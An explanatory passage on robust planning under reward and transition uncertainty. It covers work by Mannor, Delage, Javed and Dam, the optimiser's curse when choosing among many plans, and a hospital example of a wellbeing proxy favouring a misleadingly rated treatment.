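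*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) limits the pessimism by letting the parameters of only a fixed number of states differ from their best estimates. If these differences are fixed in advance and the planner cannot observe them, finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. If only the rewards are uncertain, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Erick Delage and Mannor drew a similar contrast in 2010 for plans that must reach a target score with a given probability. Part of the reason is that, for a fixed policy, the effects of changing several rewards add up, while changes in probabilities multiply along each path.

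This contrast does not always hold. Mannor and colleagues show that planning is tractable with both kinds of uncertainty if the planner sees each deviation after it happens and can adapt. Uncertain rewards can also be hard to handle under other rules for choosing a plan. Maximising the score a plan reaches with a given probability is NP-hard, according to work by Delage and Mannor that Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) cite in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*.

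Javed and colleagues plan with a probability distribution over reward functions, such as the ones that could explain a person's demonstrations. They avoid the pure worst case because earlier work found it overly pessimistic. Their method maximises

λ · (average score) + (1 − λ) · (average score over the worst reward functions)

where the second average covers a chosen share of the probability. In the worked example, A's average score is 3.5. If the worst half of the probability counts, that half is D, on which A scores 2. B scores 3 either way, so A is better when λ is above two thirds. When demonstrations left much doubt about the reward, their method did better than standard ways of learning from them.

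*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) adapts Monte Carlo tree search to handle uncertainty about both rewards and transitions. This kind of search simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. For each reward and transition distribution, the adapted version uses a set of alternatives within a chosen distance of the best estimate, and it scores actions by the worst case in both. With n simulations, the error in the estimated value shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as in the ordinary version. The robust version also performed better than the ordinary one in two small test problems when the simulator was wrong.

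The two distances are set separately, so the algorithm assumes that the worst reward and the worst transition can occur together. It cannot represent a connection between them, such as the one in the joint formula, where A is more likely to succeed if success is worth less. The reward set also describes mismatches between a simulator and the real world. One could build it from rival theories of wellbeing, but the distance would then depend on the exchange rate between the theories. Most work still concentrates on the transitions. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a set of introductory notes with the same title as the survey by Suilen and colleagues, mostly assumes that the rewards are known.

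### How optimisation selects for errors

Even if a model's errors are as often too high as too low, the plan with the highest score will tend to be one whose score is too high. Suppose the estimate V̂ is right on average for each fixed policy. Then

E[V̂(π̂)] ≥ E[V̂(π*)] = V(π*) ≥ E[V(π̂)]

The first step holds because π̂ has the highest estimate, and the last because no policy has a higher true value than π*. So on average, the chosen plan is worth no more than its score, and usually less.

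The more plans a system searches through, the more it tends to overestimate the value of the one that scores highest. If every plan is truly worth 5 and the errors in the scores are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 10 plans will score about 6.5 on average, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 will score about 8.2.

The highest-scoring plan's score tends to be too high whether the errors are in the probabilities or in the wellbeing measure. If both kinds of error are present and independent, the larger one accounts for most of the overestimate. Each kind's share is proportional to its variance, so if errors from the probabilities have a standard deviation of 2 and errors from the measure have a standard deviation of 1, the probabilities account for four fifths of the overestimate. An error that raises every plan's score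 equally does not affect the choice.

A model learned from a fixed dataset makes its largest errors where the data are thin. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, explains that a policy optimised in such a model learns to exploit regions the data do not cover. The model may wrongly predict great success there, and nothing in the data contradicts it. This is why Berdoz and Wattenhofer need a model that is accurate for every state and action. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* describes a version of the simulation lemma that covers models trained on one policy's data, but its bound has an extra term for how far the new policy departs from the old one. Rigter's remedy is to train the model to make pessimistic predictions about actions missing from the data.

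The same reasoning applies to a wellbeing measure. Suppose a hospital uses H to compare 1,000 treatments, but D is the correct measure. The top-scoring treatment is likely to be one that H overrates more than most, such as a drug that keeps patients content while they give up everything they had wanted to do. H and D might agree closely about most ordinary treatments, so testing H on those would not reveal the problem.

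An analyst who knows roughly how large the errors are can correct for the selection. If the plans' true values average 5, the errors average zero, and both have a standard deviation of 1, then on average half of any estimate's distance from 5 is error. A plan that scores 6.5 should therefore count as 5.75. Past forecasts show how large the errors in transition probabilities tend to be, but there is no comparable record for H and D.
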